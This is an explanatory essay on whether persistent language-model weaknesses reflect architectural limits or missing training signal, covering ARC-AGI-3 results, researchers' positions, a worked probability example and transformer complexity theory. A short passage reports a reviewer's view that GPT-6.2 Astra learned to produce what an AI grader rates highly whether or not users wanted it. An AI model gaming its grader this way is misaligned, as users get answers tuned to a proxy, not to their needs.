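# Do persistent AI weaknesses reflect limits of the architecture or missing training signal?

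## What do the two explanations of a persistent weakness say?

Large language models are programs that generate text, and increasingly operate other software, using patterns learned from enormous amounts of writing. Their abilities are very uneven. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. By late November, OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi judged that the new model could solve very difficult problems but struggled to tell what its user wanted from it. This is a reviewer's opinion rather than a measurement, and thezvi had thought the problem was in the past.

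In April 2026 The Indian Express contrasted two episodes. Systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, leading chatbots told a software engineer in Sri Lanka to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away, although he had said he needed to take his car there. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" for this uneven performance.

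Researchers explain persistent weaknesses in two ways. The first is that they come from the network's architecture, or from deep learning as a whole. The second is that the architecture is adequate but the models never received the training signal they needed.

### From network to released model

A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations that use billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Almost all current models use the transformer, a design in which each position in a text draws information from other positions through "attention". The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. A single pass is one run of the network from input to next token, with no intermediate text. To produce a whole answer, the program adds each new token to the text and runs the network again.

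Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In the long first phase, pretraining, the model sees a fragment of a sentence without its last word, predicts the word, and learns from its mistakes, as Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes. It learns by gradient descent, which works out what small change to each weight would have reduced the error and then makes those changes. The largest models go through almost all the available text on the internet this way, and pick up grammar and a great deal of knowledge.

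Developers then train the model further on smaller collections of examples that show the behaviour they want. After or alongside this, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. By working through thousands of mathematics problems, a model can learn which methods reach the right answer. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because the reward is verifiable, meaning that a program can compare the answer with a known number. Computer code suits it too, since it can be checked with a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. In this phase, models also practise writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer and that the model can read back.

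A model stops learning when it is released. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models "learn essentially *nothing*", and that human experts have to rebuild a model with new data if it does not suit its new surroundings. A chatbot can remember a user's name without any change to its weights because its harness, the software that manages the model's context, memory and tools, puts the name back into the text the model reads. The training signal is everything that shaped the weights before release (data, rewards and the results of the model's own actions).

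### When a weakness counts as persistent

Every model has failings that nobody has tried to fix, and those are little evidence about the network's design. A weakness is persistent if it remains after developers have made a substantial, deliberate effort to remove it through data, rewards, design or money. Failing the question about the car may not count as persistent, since developers had little reason to work on it before someone pointed it out.

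An apparent limit can also disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments without instructions, where the player has to explore, infer the goal and plan. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, released it in March 2026. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Replays showed models noticing what a single action did but drawing the wrong general rule from it, and mistaking the environment for some other game. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for the new model under ARC Prize's standard conditions. Anyone who had attributed the spring failures to a limit of the transformer would have had to withdraw the claim or explain what had changed.

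Outsiders cannot easily tell what OpenAI changed, which may have been the network, the data or the rewards. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of the field, complained on the day of the launch that little was known about how the system works (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). Laboratories rarely publish how much effort they put into fixing a particular weakness, so outsiders usually have to guess.

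The best evidence that the guess is hard comes from an earlier ARC test, in which the solver sees small grids of coloured squares as plain integers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, gave such grids to Google's Gemini 3 without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the correct ARC codes. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC material was well represented in the model and that the test had become possible to overfit, "accidentally or intentionally", though they could not determine which. Published scores can also change. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five changed figures. One was the model's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

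### How much the architectural claim covers

Critics of the architecture make claims of different strengths. The mildest is that a network of a given size can do only so much computing between input and next token, so for some problems no setting of its weights will give the answer in a single pass. Binghui Peng and his colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with fewer than a certain number of weights cannot reliably combine facts, such as who Chopin's father was and when that man was born. Chain of thought loosens such limits by breaking a large problem into smaller ones, so the single-pass claim alone explains little about models that write thousands of words before they answer.

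A stronger claim is that transformer-based systems keep certain weaknesses even with chain of thought and tools. The strongest claim is that the weaknesses come from deep learning itself, meaning gradient descent on a fixed set of examples, whatever the network's architecture. If that is right, replacing the transformer with another network would not remove them.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found the company AMI Labs, holds the claim about whole systems. Speaking at Brown University in April 2026, he called current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His main reason is that an agent cannot plan well unless it can predict what its actions will do, and he thinks almost none of today's agents can make such predictions. They lack a world model, a system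 that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that next-word prediction works because symbols, unlike the physical world, are discrete and compressible.

LeCun thinks more training does not help. On The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025), he dismissed synthetic data, hired human tutors and new variants of reinforcement learning as "just never going to work". On 16 September 2026, two weeks after Astra's launch, he repeated that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). He does not reject deep learning. His alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, is still a neural network that learns by gradient descent, but it predicts an abstract representation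 of what comes next instead of the next word.

Astra's results are evidence against part of this. In one test, ARC Prize let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program that modelled the patrols and another that compared its predictions with what then happened. That looks like an agent predicting the consequences of its actions. But the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, as ARC Prize stresses, so success in them is weak evidence of how a model would do in a kitchen or on a road.

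Marcus says that deep learning fails on its own. He has argued for over twenty years that neural networks need to work together with explicit symbols and rules, a combination known as neurosymbolic AI. In a November 2026 interview, covered in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he accuses companies of having quietly adopted this approach since late 2023 by surrounding their models with ordinary code. The article cites a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which estimated that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop. The figure doesn't show how much of the assistant's success comes from that infrastructure.

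A transformer with a harness is therefore close to what Marcus has been asking for. He does not claim that such a system must fail, but he doubts its robustness and expects it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra kept notes on positions, rules and planned moves in a compact algebraic shorthand. Marcus found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product used symbolic world models. A defender of neural networks could also cite these notes as support, since the model produced the shorthand itself. If symbols that a network has learned to write count as symbolic AI, it is hard to say what result would refute Marcus.

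François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, goes furthest. His laboratory, Ndea, announced in April 2026 that it was building "An alternative to Deep Learning itself" called Symbolic Descent. He objects that classical deep learning fits a curve to input-output pairs and produces a static network, which can only approximate new answers from that curve. Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". He makes an exception for systems that adapt while they work on a problem. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling ARC 3 and his path to AGI* reports that he credited such adaptation with the first significant progress on ARC. Chollet and colleagues rank the invention of trained chain of thought with that of the transformer, but they still want new ideas, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning.

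ARC Prize, part of Chollet's camp, had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. In September, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). Astra achieved that result with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. Its best score was 99.9% with that harness and 62.7% with the standard one, where it has only the notes it chooses to keep. Because one model's score can differ this much between harnesses, anyone claiming a limit of "transformer-based systems" should specify the system.

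Doubts like these are common among specialists. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI experts in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. But the survey question doesn't separate the two explanations, because someone who thinks that models lack the right rewards could also have answered "unlikely".

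### Which part of the signal is missing

People who blame the training signal disagree about what it lacks. Some, including Karpathy and the researcher Jason Wei, think it lacks a verifiable reward. They argue that models improve fastest where a program can check the answer. No program can check whether a reply was what the user had in mind, so developers have to rely on human ratings or a second AI model as the grader, and a model may then learn to please the grader. That would fit thezvi's complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

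Another version attributes the weakness to the data, because the internet records what people write and contains comparatively little about the physical world. LeCun holds this version too. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued at a summit in Paris in July 2026 that a small child learns more about the world by simply looking at it than the largest language model learns from all the writing on the internet. Someone who held only this version would expect a present-day model to catch up if developers trained it on enough video. LeCun does not, because he thinks predicting the next token is the wrong method for such material.

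The remaining missing-signal claim is about interaction. Its best-known proponents, David Silver and Richard Sutton, argue that a system that never acts on its environment cannot get beyond what people already know. Dupoux and colleagues agree, and add that a larger data set would not solve the problem because real life keeps changing and always produces cases that the training data did not contain. Such cases are out of distribution, meaning different in kind from the training cases, while test cases of the same kind are in distribution. A system that learned from its own experience could adjust to out-of-distribution cases. LeCun, the best-known opponent of language models, is one of the paper's three authors, so he has put his name to two of the three missing-signal claims.

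Chollet also accepts part of each explanation. He and his colleagues say that AI can already automate a type of task reliably, "with no new science needed", on two conditions: the pretraining data cover the necessary knowledge, and the task gives verifiable feedback. For such tasks, the remaining work is collecting knowledge and building checkers. Other tasks require new science. By contrast, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, still holds that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the length of training, according to Infobae. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, disagree about how far training on some tasks improves performance on others.

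### A network that could solve the task and does not learn to

A third possibility is a learning failure, in which some setting of the network's weights would solve the task but training doesn't find it. Whether such a setting exists is a question of expressivity, and whether training finds it is a question of learnability. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that chain of thought lets transformers solve harder classes of problems. Ye cautioned in Quanta Magazine that the result shows what a model could compute in theory, and that whether it gets there depends on how developers train it.

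An experiment by Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues shows what such a failure might look like. In early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. The team suspected a shortage of examples, so they trained the older GPT-3 further on 1.8 million multiplications. It then did very well on new problems similar to those in its training set, which included three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit problems. But it got only 2% of four-digit by three-digit problems right. Dziri concluded that it had not learned the underlying procedure.

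People who blame the architecture can cite this result as evidence because the training signal looks ample. The transformer was trained on many examples with exact answers, but gradient descent still found a solution that worked only near the training cases. People who blame the signal argue that if weights that multiply correctly exist, the training was at fault, and examples that show the intermediate steps or cover more lengths might have led to those weights.

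Fixing a weakness does not always show whether the architecture or missing training signal caused it. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and colleagues gave a transformer extra information about the position of each digit in a number. After training on 20-digit additions, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model without the extra information. Andrew Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, took this to suggest that basic interventions might do a lot without a new architecture. But the extra information changed how numbers enter the network, which a critic of the transformer could fairly call a change to its design.

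## Which observations would tell the two explanations apart?

Both explanations fit Goldstein's addition result, so it does little to separate them. An observation separates them only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The table below applies this rule to six possible observations about a persistent weakness. "Architectural limit" here means that the network cannot overcome the weakness however developers train it, even with a chain of thought. "Missing signal" means that the same network would overcome it with suitable data, rewards or practice.

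| Observation | Under an architectural limit | Under missing signal | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that no weights suffice | Possible | Impossible for any system the proof covers | The proof may cover a simpler system than the one in use |
| Failure after ample direct training | Expected | Unlikely | The examples may have had gaps, or training may have missed weights that exist |
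| Success on trained cases but not on new ones | Expected | Expected if the examples were narrow, unlikely if they were varied | People disagree about which cases are new |
| The needed information is inside the network but unused | Unlikely, unless the limit lies between the information and the answer | Expected | A researcher may be able to read out information that the network cannot use |
| The weakness goes away when only the architecture changes | Expected | Unlikely | The new design may only learn faster from the same signal |
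| The weakness goes away when only the training changes | Impossible, unless the success is spurious | Expected | The model may have memorised the test cases |

### What each observation is worth

Only a proof that no weights would let the architecture do the task could settle a case by itself, because no training could then fix the weakness. Such a proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, so a proof about a single forward pass does not cover a model that writes a chain of thought.

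Failure after ample direct training is the strongest evidence against the missing-signal explanation. GPT-3's trouble with multiplication looks like such a case. To judge whether the training was ample, researchers could give the same examples to a network of another design, or check how many examples the same network needed to learn a similar task. Even a clear failure may mean that training did not find a solution the network could represent. That would support critics who blame deep learning as a whole more than those who say a transformer cannot represent the solution.

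If a model succeeds only on the kinds of case it was trained on, the result is harder to interpret. The forum post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* collects excerpts from an early 2026 interview with Howard, a machine learning teacher who helped to invent language models. Like Chollet, he thinks of a model as a fitted curve, and he adds that such a curve becomes erratic outside the region the data cover. If he is right, models will fail on new cases, but a model that lacked varied examples would fail on them too. Researchers could distinguish the explanations by adding more kinds of training case in stages while keeping some kinds out of training. Missing signal becomes more likely if the score on those kinds rises with each addition, and an architectural limit becomes more likely if it stays flat.

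Researchers can sometimes test whether a network holds a piece of information by training a small separate program to read it from the network's internal numbers, as some have done with models that misread images. If the information is there and the model still answers wrongly, it is difficult to argue that the network could not extract it. Training may never have rewarded the model for using it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a transformer on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network formed a general method for such sums while it still held memorised answers. Those answers impaired its results on new sums until a later phase of the same training removed them. The architecture was not the obstacle here, though modular addition is a toy task.

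If a weakness goes away when only the architecture changes, the new design is sufficient to fix it, but the old one was not necessarily incapable. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give an example from vision research in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Earlier work had suggested that some visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones, but their own study suggested that feedback might not be necessary. To tell the two explanations apart in language models, researchers would need to train the old and new networks on several amounts of data. If the old network's score levels off well below the new one's, the result favours an architectural limit. If its score only rises more slowly, the old network may have needed more of the same signal.

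If a weakness goes away when only the training changes, then suitable weights exist and gradient descent can reach them, which is all the missing-signal explanation requires. The comparison must use fresh test cases and keep the network's size and design, the harness and the length of the chain of thought the same. The objection that the model needed far more examples than a person would is about efficiency and needs its own evidence.

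### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher has no idea which explanation of a weakness is right and gives each a 50% chance. We can picture this as 2,000 weaknesses, 1,000 caused by an architectural limit and 1,000 by missing training signal. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

Suppose 1,000 weaknesses come from an architectural limit and 1,000 from missing training signal, and developers train a network directly and extensively on each one. The training fails with probability 0.7 if the cause is a limit, since some models will pass the test by a shortcut, and with probability 0.1 if the cause is missing signal. It therefore fails for 700 weaknesses in the first group and 100 in the second. Since 700 of these 800 failures come from a limit, a researcher who sees the training fail should put the probability of a limit at 87.5%.

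Then another team gives the same network a better signal, such as examples that show every intermediate step, and the network succeeds. Of the 800 weaknesses, 700 come from a limit and 100 from missing signal. The probability of success is 0.05 under a limit and 0.6 under missing signal, which leaves 35 weaknesses from a limit and 60 from missing signal. The probability of a limit falls to 35 out of 95, or about 37%.

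The probability of a limit remains this high after the network succeeds because the success could be spurious. If the limit is real, true success is impossible, so the 0.05 is the chance of a spurious success, perhaps because test cases leaked into the training data. If the team checked the success on fresh cases and cut that chance to 0.005, the probability of a limit would drop below 6%.

The first step depends heavily on the word "ample". If the developers had made only a brief attempt, failure would have been likely under both explanations. If its probability were 0.9 under an architectural limit and 0.6 under missing training signal, the researcher's confidence in an architectural limit would rise from 50% to only 60%.

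### What a poor performance reveals

A single failure does little to tell the two explanations apart, and it may not reflect an inability. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence (what a system knows or can do) from performance (how it behaves on a particular occasion). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that native English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the correct form. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but the cause may be poor motor control. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows in which some objects floated, the babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

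Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test of an ability always means lacking that ability. In one of their cases, Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled sentences with deeply nested clauses better than language models did. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been tested without any preparation. Once he put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

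The amount of computation can matter as much as the instructions. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its internal state a variable number of times before it answers. In one test sentence, someone made lamps by putting glow sticks into jars and had to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The required form of the answer can also hide an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues on false-belief tests, which ask what a person with mistaken information will think. A model that cannot reply in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right ending.

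However, people can stretch this defence too far. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf agree. But unreliable counting is itself a persistent weakness, so we still need to ask whether it comes from the architecture or from missing training signal.

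A defence is more convincing if researchers identify the obstacle, remove it and test again. Firestone describes a project that did this with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so the researchers taught him American Sign Language. He still learned far fewer words than children with matched experience, and he never acquired its grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

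A lack of competence can come from the architecture or from missing training. Firestone also mentions English speakers who do not understand Mandarin. They lack that competence, as Nim lacked grammar, but most of them would have it if they had grown up in Beijing. Nim's case is more like an architectural limit because he had a human upbringing and instruction similar to a child's. The equivalent for a language model is to remove the obstacles in the test and also give the model ample direct training.

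Successes also need careful interpretation. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries", under suitable conditions. The reliability requirement excludes lucky successes, and the definition also excludes coincidental ones, such as a memorised answer.

### Observations that leave the odds unchanged

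Persistence is weak evidence when nobody outside the laboratories knows how hard developers tried to fix the weakness. In the discussion under *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, one commenter suggests several reasons why models have been poor at spatial reasoning: the network may be too shallow or unable to benefit from extra computing at answer time, the training text may contain too few spatial examples, the models may be too small, or people may have a head start from evolution. The commenter adds that several kinds of intervention had helped, but none had brought language models to human level. The weakness could persist for any of these reasons. To learn more, researchers would need to know how many training examples developers had aimed at spatial reasoning, how varied these were, and how much computing developers had used.

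Fixing a weakness with an outside tool does not distinguish the explanations either. A calculator will correct a model's multiplication whether the network was incapable of it or had never learned it. Another commenter built a private test in which a model could try out several simple tools and then had to use them to produce a target pattern. Nearly all the differences in score came from the software around the model. That matters to users but reveals little about the network.

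Peng's result on one-layer transformers also doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because it is true whichever one holds for a large model that writes a chain of thought. Such a theorem can suggest where to look for a limit, but it counts as evidence only if it extends to networks that have many layers and write a chain of thought.

### How each side can avoid refutation

A defender of the missing-signal explanation can answer any failed training run with "not enough data yet", so the claim is nearly impossible to refute unless it comes with a budget. One critic of language models conceded in the same discussion that a system imitating people perfectly would reproduce human cognition, at least in its inputs and outputs, but added that perfect imitation might be too far away to reach in practice. In the invented example, answering "not enough data yet" amounts to raising the 0.1 after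 seeing the result. If failure is as likely under missing signal as under a limit, no failed training run can count against missing signal.

When a weakness disappears, critics of the architecture can just as easily point to another failure, since models will always have some. Howard's argument can avoid refutation in another way too. He says that models cannot go far beyond their training data but can combine parts of it in an enormous number of ways. He called it interpolation between existing compilers and Rust code when Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote a C compiler in the programming language Rust. But when a model says something foolish, he concludes that it has left its training data.

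His evidence about the compiler was that its code repeated a design decision from LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. LLVM's creator now regards that decision as a mistake and says nobody else had copied it. This is a good reason to think that Claude was imitating LLVM there, but it does not make the general claim testable. A commenter objected that blaming the training distribution after a failure "explains nothing unless the failures can be predicted in advance". Another suggested testing small departures from familiar tasks, like the shuffled alphabets, because people can specify these beforehand.

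The two explanations can be tested against each other if they make different predictions about the same network, task and training budget. Suppose the task is to follow written directions through a floor plan, where a program can generate the problems and check the answers. Someone who blames missing training signal could predict that a particular network, trained on at most a million varied problems, will get 95% right on plans larger than any it trained on. Someone who blames the architecture could predict that no training within that budget will lift this network above 60% on the larger plans, but that a network of the same size with a specified different design will reach 95% with the same examples. These figures are only illustrative. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on how long the chain of thought can be and whether the networks can use tools.

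If the original network reaches 95%, the critic is wrong. If it stays below 60% and the alternative succeeds, the defender is wrong and the critic may be right. If neither network learns the task, or the original one ends at 80%, both predictions are false. A defender who then asks for ten million problems is making a new claim, which may be true but should be judged separately from the old one. The same applies to a critic who switches to another task.

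### How the 2026 survey identifies architectural failures

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a review in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, classifies failures by type of reasoning and by type of failure. The second classification has three categories. "Fundamental" failures are "usually intrinsic to LLM architectures" and appear across many tasks, application-specific limitations belong to particular domains, and robustness issues are inconsistent results when a question changes slightly. Live Science covered the review in a 2026 article, *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, reporting that the research suggests architectural constraints may limit how much more intelligent today's AI tools can get.

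The working test for a fundamental failure is mainly its breadth, meaning how many models and kinds of problem it affects. Breadth is weak evidence about the cause, because a gap in the training signal could be equally broad. Most language models learn to predict the next token on much the same internet text. If that text or that task leaves something out, the resulting weakness will show up in nearly all models and in many kinds of problem.

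Song and colleagues do not hold consistently to the architectural reading. Elsewhere in the survey they attribute fundamental failures to "architectural or training constraints". They class models' cognitive biases, such as favouring information that confirms an earlier assumption, as fundamental, but trace them only partly to the architecture, in which each position in the text can draw only on earlier positions. They also trace these biases to the training signal, through biased writing in the pretraining data and biased human raters. The application-specific label does not rule out an architectural cause either. They apply it to failures to infer what other people believe, which they blame partly on the architecture.

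We can compare the table with the evidence on the reversal curse, one of their examples of a fundamental failure. A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A". Berglund and colleagues first observed this in GPT-type models, but later work found that it did not affect BERT, an older Google model that is also a transformer, so the transformer alone cannot be the cause. Researchers have blamed the training of GPT-type models, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it, whereas BERT learns to fill in blanks from the words on both sides. But BERT also differs in design, because its attention runs in both directions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

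The remedies Song and colleagues list for the reversal curse all change the data, for example by adding facts in reversed order or rearranging parts of sentences. One paper they cite also treats the problem as one of data, arguing that more scale alone cannot solve it because most facts appear rarely in text. If the remedies work, the curse is a weakness that goes away when only the training changes. But a model that has seen every fact in both orders may not have learned to reverse facts itself, so a critic could fairly ask for a test on facts that appeared in only one order.

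The survey's case for an architectural limit is stronger for counting. Models still count unreliably, including those that write long chains of thought, and training on examples has not produced robust counting. Song and colleagues conclude that the causes lie largely in the architecture and recommend new designs. But their list of causes also includes the composition of the training data and tokenisation, the way text is cut into tokens. Developers can change tokenisation while keeping the transformer. Song and colleagues also don't say how much training developers had aimed at counting, so it is hard to judge how strongly the persistent failures support an architectural explanation.

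They note that the use of outside tools increasingly overshadows research on models' own arithmetic. Developers may therefore have had little reason to keep working on this weakness, which would make its persistence weaker evidence of an architectural limit. Several proposed remedies again involve training, such as using examples that spell out each step or write the digits in reverse order.

The survey reports a study by Shojaee and colleagues in which models suffered an "accuracy collapse" on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as the puzzles grew. It also notes Lawsen's objection that the experiment's design may have treated the models unfairly, in which case the collapse may not show a lack of competence. The survey says the root causes of some failures remain unclear, including failures to combine several facts. The models it names, such as GPT-4, o1 and o3-mini, are also much older than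 GPT-6 Astra, so researchers would have to repeat many of the tests to know which failures remain. Because the survey set out to collect failures, it would have found many whatever their cause.

Song told Live Science that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures", which is a narrower claim than the report's opening and is compatible with both explanations. He said human-level reasoning may need new architectures as well as better robustness training and interaction with the physical world. The claim that researchers have basically found the limits of transformers came from Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, whom Live Science also interviewed.

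Song and colleagues propose keeping a permanent collection of known failures and regularly testing the latest models on it. This would show which weaknesses last. If developers also disclosed how much training they had aimed at each weakness, outsiders could begin to judge whether its persistence points to a limit of the architecture.

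## What can a transformer provably not compute?

Theorists have proved that transformers cannot do certain tasks, whatever their weights. Most of these proofs cover only a single forward pass, and some depend on unproven conjectures. Popular accounts of these results go well beyond what has been proved.

### Why a fixed number of layers limits a single pass

Each layer of a transformer uses attention once to collect information for every position in the text, then does a small calculation on what it collected for each one. A longer text adds positions, which the network processes in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. A network with 40 layers therefore has 40 rounds in which one result can build on another, however long the text is.

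Directed graph reachability shows why this could matter. The input is a list of one-way links between points, such as A to F, F to C and C to K, and the question is whether a path leads from one given point to another. The obvious method follows one link at a time, and each link must be followed before the next can be looked up. A faster method finds all pairs of points at most two links apart in the first round, joins those pairs into routes of up to four links in the second, and covers routes of about a thousand links in ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the graph, and the method has to keep track of every pair of points, which means about a million pairs for a thousand points.

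Complexity theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine some bits into one. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output, which is how many steps must happen one after another. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits can use threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough.

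Attention computes weighted averages, and TC0 circuits, which are threshold circuits of constant depth, can do the sums and divisions this requires. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith used this in 2022 to prove that TC0 circuits can simulate a transformer with a simplified form of attention, and later work extended the proof to the form that real models use. So if the precision of the network's numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the text, a single pass cannot solve any problem outside TC0.

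TC0 includes counting, adding and multiplying whole numbers, and deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s (parity). The theorem therefore cannot explain why models miscount letters or why GPT-3 failed on multiplications of unfamiliar lengths. It also does not guarantee that a transformer can do these things, because TC0 is only an upper bound.

Reachability is probably outside TC0, but nobody has proved it. The argument relies on the conjecture, which most specialists believe, that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuits can get deeper as the input grows, but only logarithmically. Theorists have proved limits on more restricted networks without relying on a conjecture. If each attention head can look at only one position ("hard attention"), or if the network rounds every calculation to a fixed precision, a single pass stays inside AC0, which is TC0 without threshold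 gates. Proofs from the 1980s show that AC0 contains neither parity nor majority (whether at least half the bits are 1).

Real computers round to a fixed precision, so no real transformer can get majority right in a single pass at every length. But in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on strings of up to 32 bits, and some still got majority right at 256 bits, the longest length tested. The proof guarantees a failure at some length, but that length may be far beyond anything people use.

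### What chain of thought adds and what it costs

Chain of thought adds rounds of computation, because each new token triggers another pass that can build on the earlier ones. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that a transformer with enough intermediate steps can simulate any computation.

Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, showed in 2024 that a transformer can carry out roughly one step of ordinary computation for each token in its chain of thought. Li and colleagues showed that T tokens are enough for any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal found that a chain of thought adds little if its length grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. If it can grow polynomially, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

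A model can solve reachability by writing out a fairly short search. It can write down the starting point, then the points its links lead to, then the points those link to, and stop when the target appears or there is nothing new to add. It examines each link once, so a graph with 100 points and 100 links should take a few hundred tokens. Other problems require much longer outputs, and theorists have proved minimum lengths for some of them. A model that has to answer in one word, or that runs out of tokens halfway, is again limited to roughly what it can compute in a single pass.

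These theorems are about expressivity and say nothing on learnability. They also assume that the model carries out every step correctly.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

TC0 is only one of several mathematical theories of what a transformer can compute, and they often conflict. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson determined whether each of 19 tasks is easy or hard for a single pass under each of seven theories, and proved new results where the literature had gaps. The tasks include majority, parity, binary addition, matching nested brackets, looking up the symbol at a given position, and reachability. Another is "k-hop induction", in which the model finds the previous occurrence of the last symbol and moves to the symbol after it. In the string "b a c a", one hop leads to "c".

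They then ran three experiments:

- They trained a small four-layer transformer from scratch on each task, with inputs of 8 to 256 items and up to 65,536 training examples, and tested it on new examples of the same size.
- They trained transformers on inputs of up to 32 items and tested them on inputs of up to 256, trying 27 combinations of network size and ways of encoding position.
- They gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

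A task counted as easy if at least one trained network or language model scored 90% or more at the largest size, on a scale where the best constant answer usually scores zero. The table shows how many predictions matched the outcome. Its last row, a comparison that the paper does not make, shows the result of predicting that every task is hard.

| Theory | How it pictures a transformer | Trained, same size (of 19) | Trained, longer inputs (of 16) | Pretrained models (of 17) |
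|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head looks at one earlier position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Each head looks at one position, in either direction | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | Heads average over positions | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Heads can only count earlier positions that have some property | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Positions are computers that exchange limited messages and have unlimited power | 10 | 8 | 4 |
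| BAPO | Only a little information passes from earlier text to later text | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Training struggles if changing one bit often changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Call everything hard | None | 11 | 10 | 15 |

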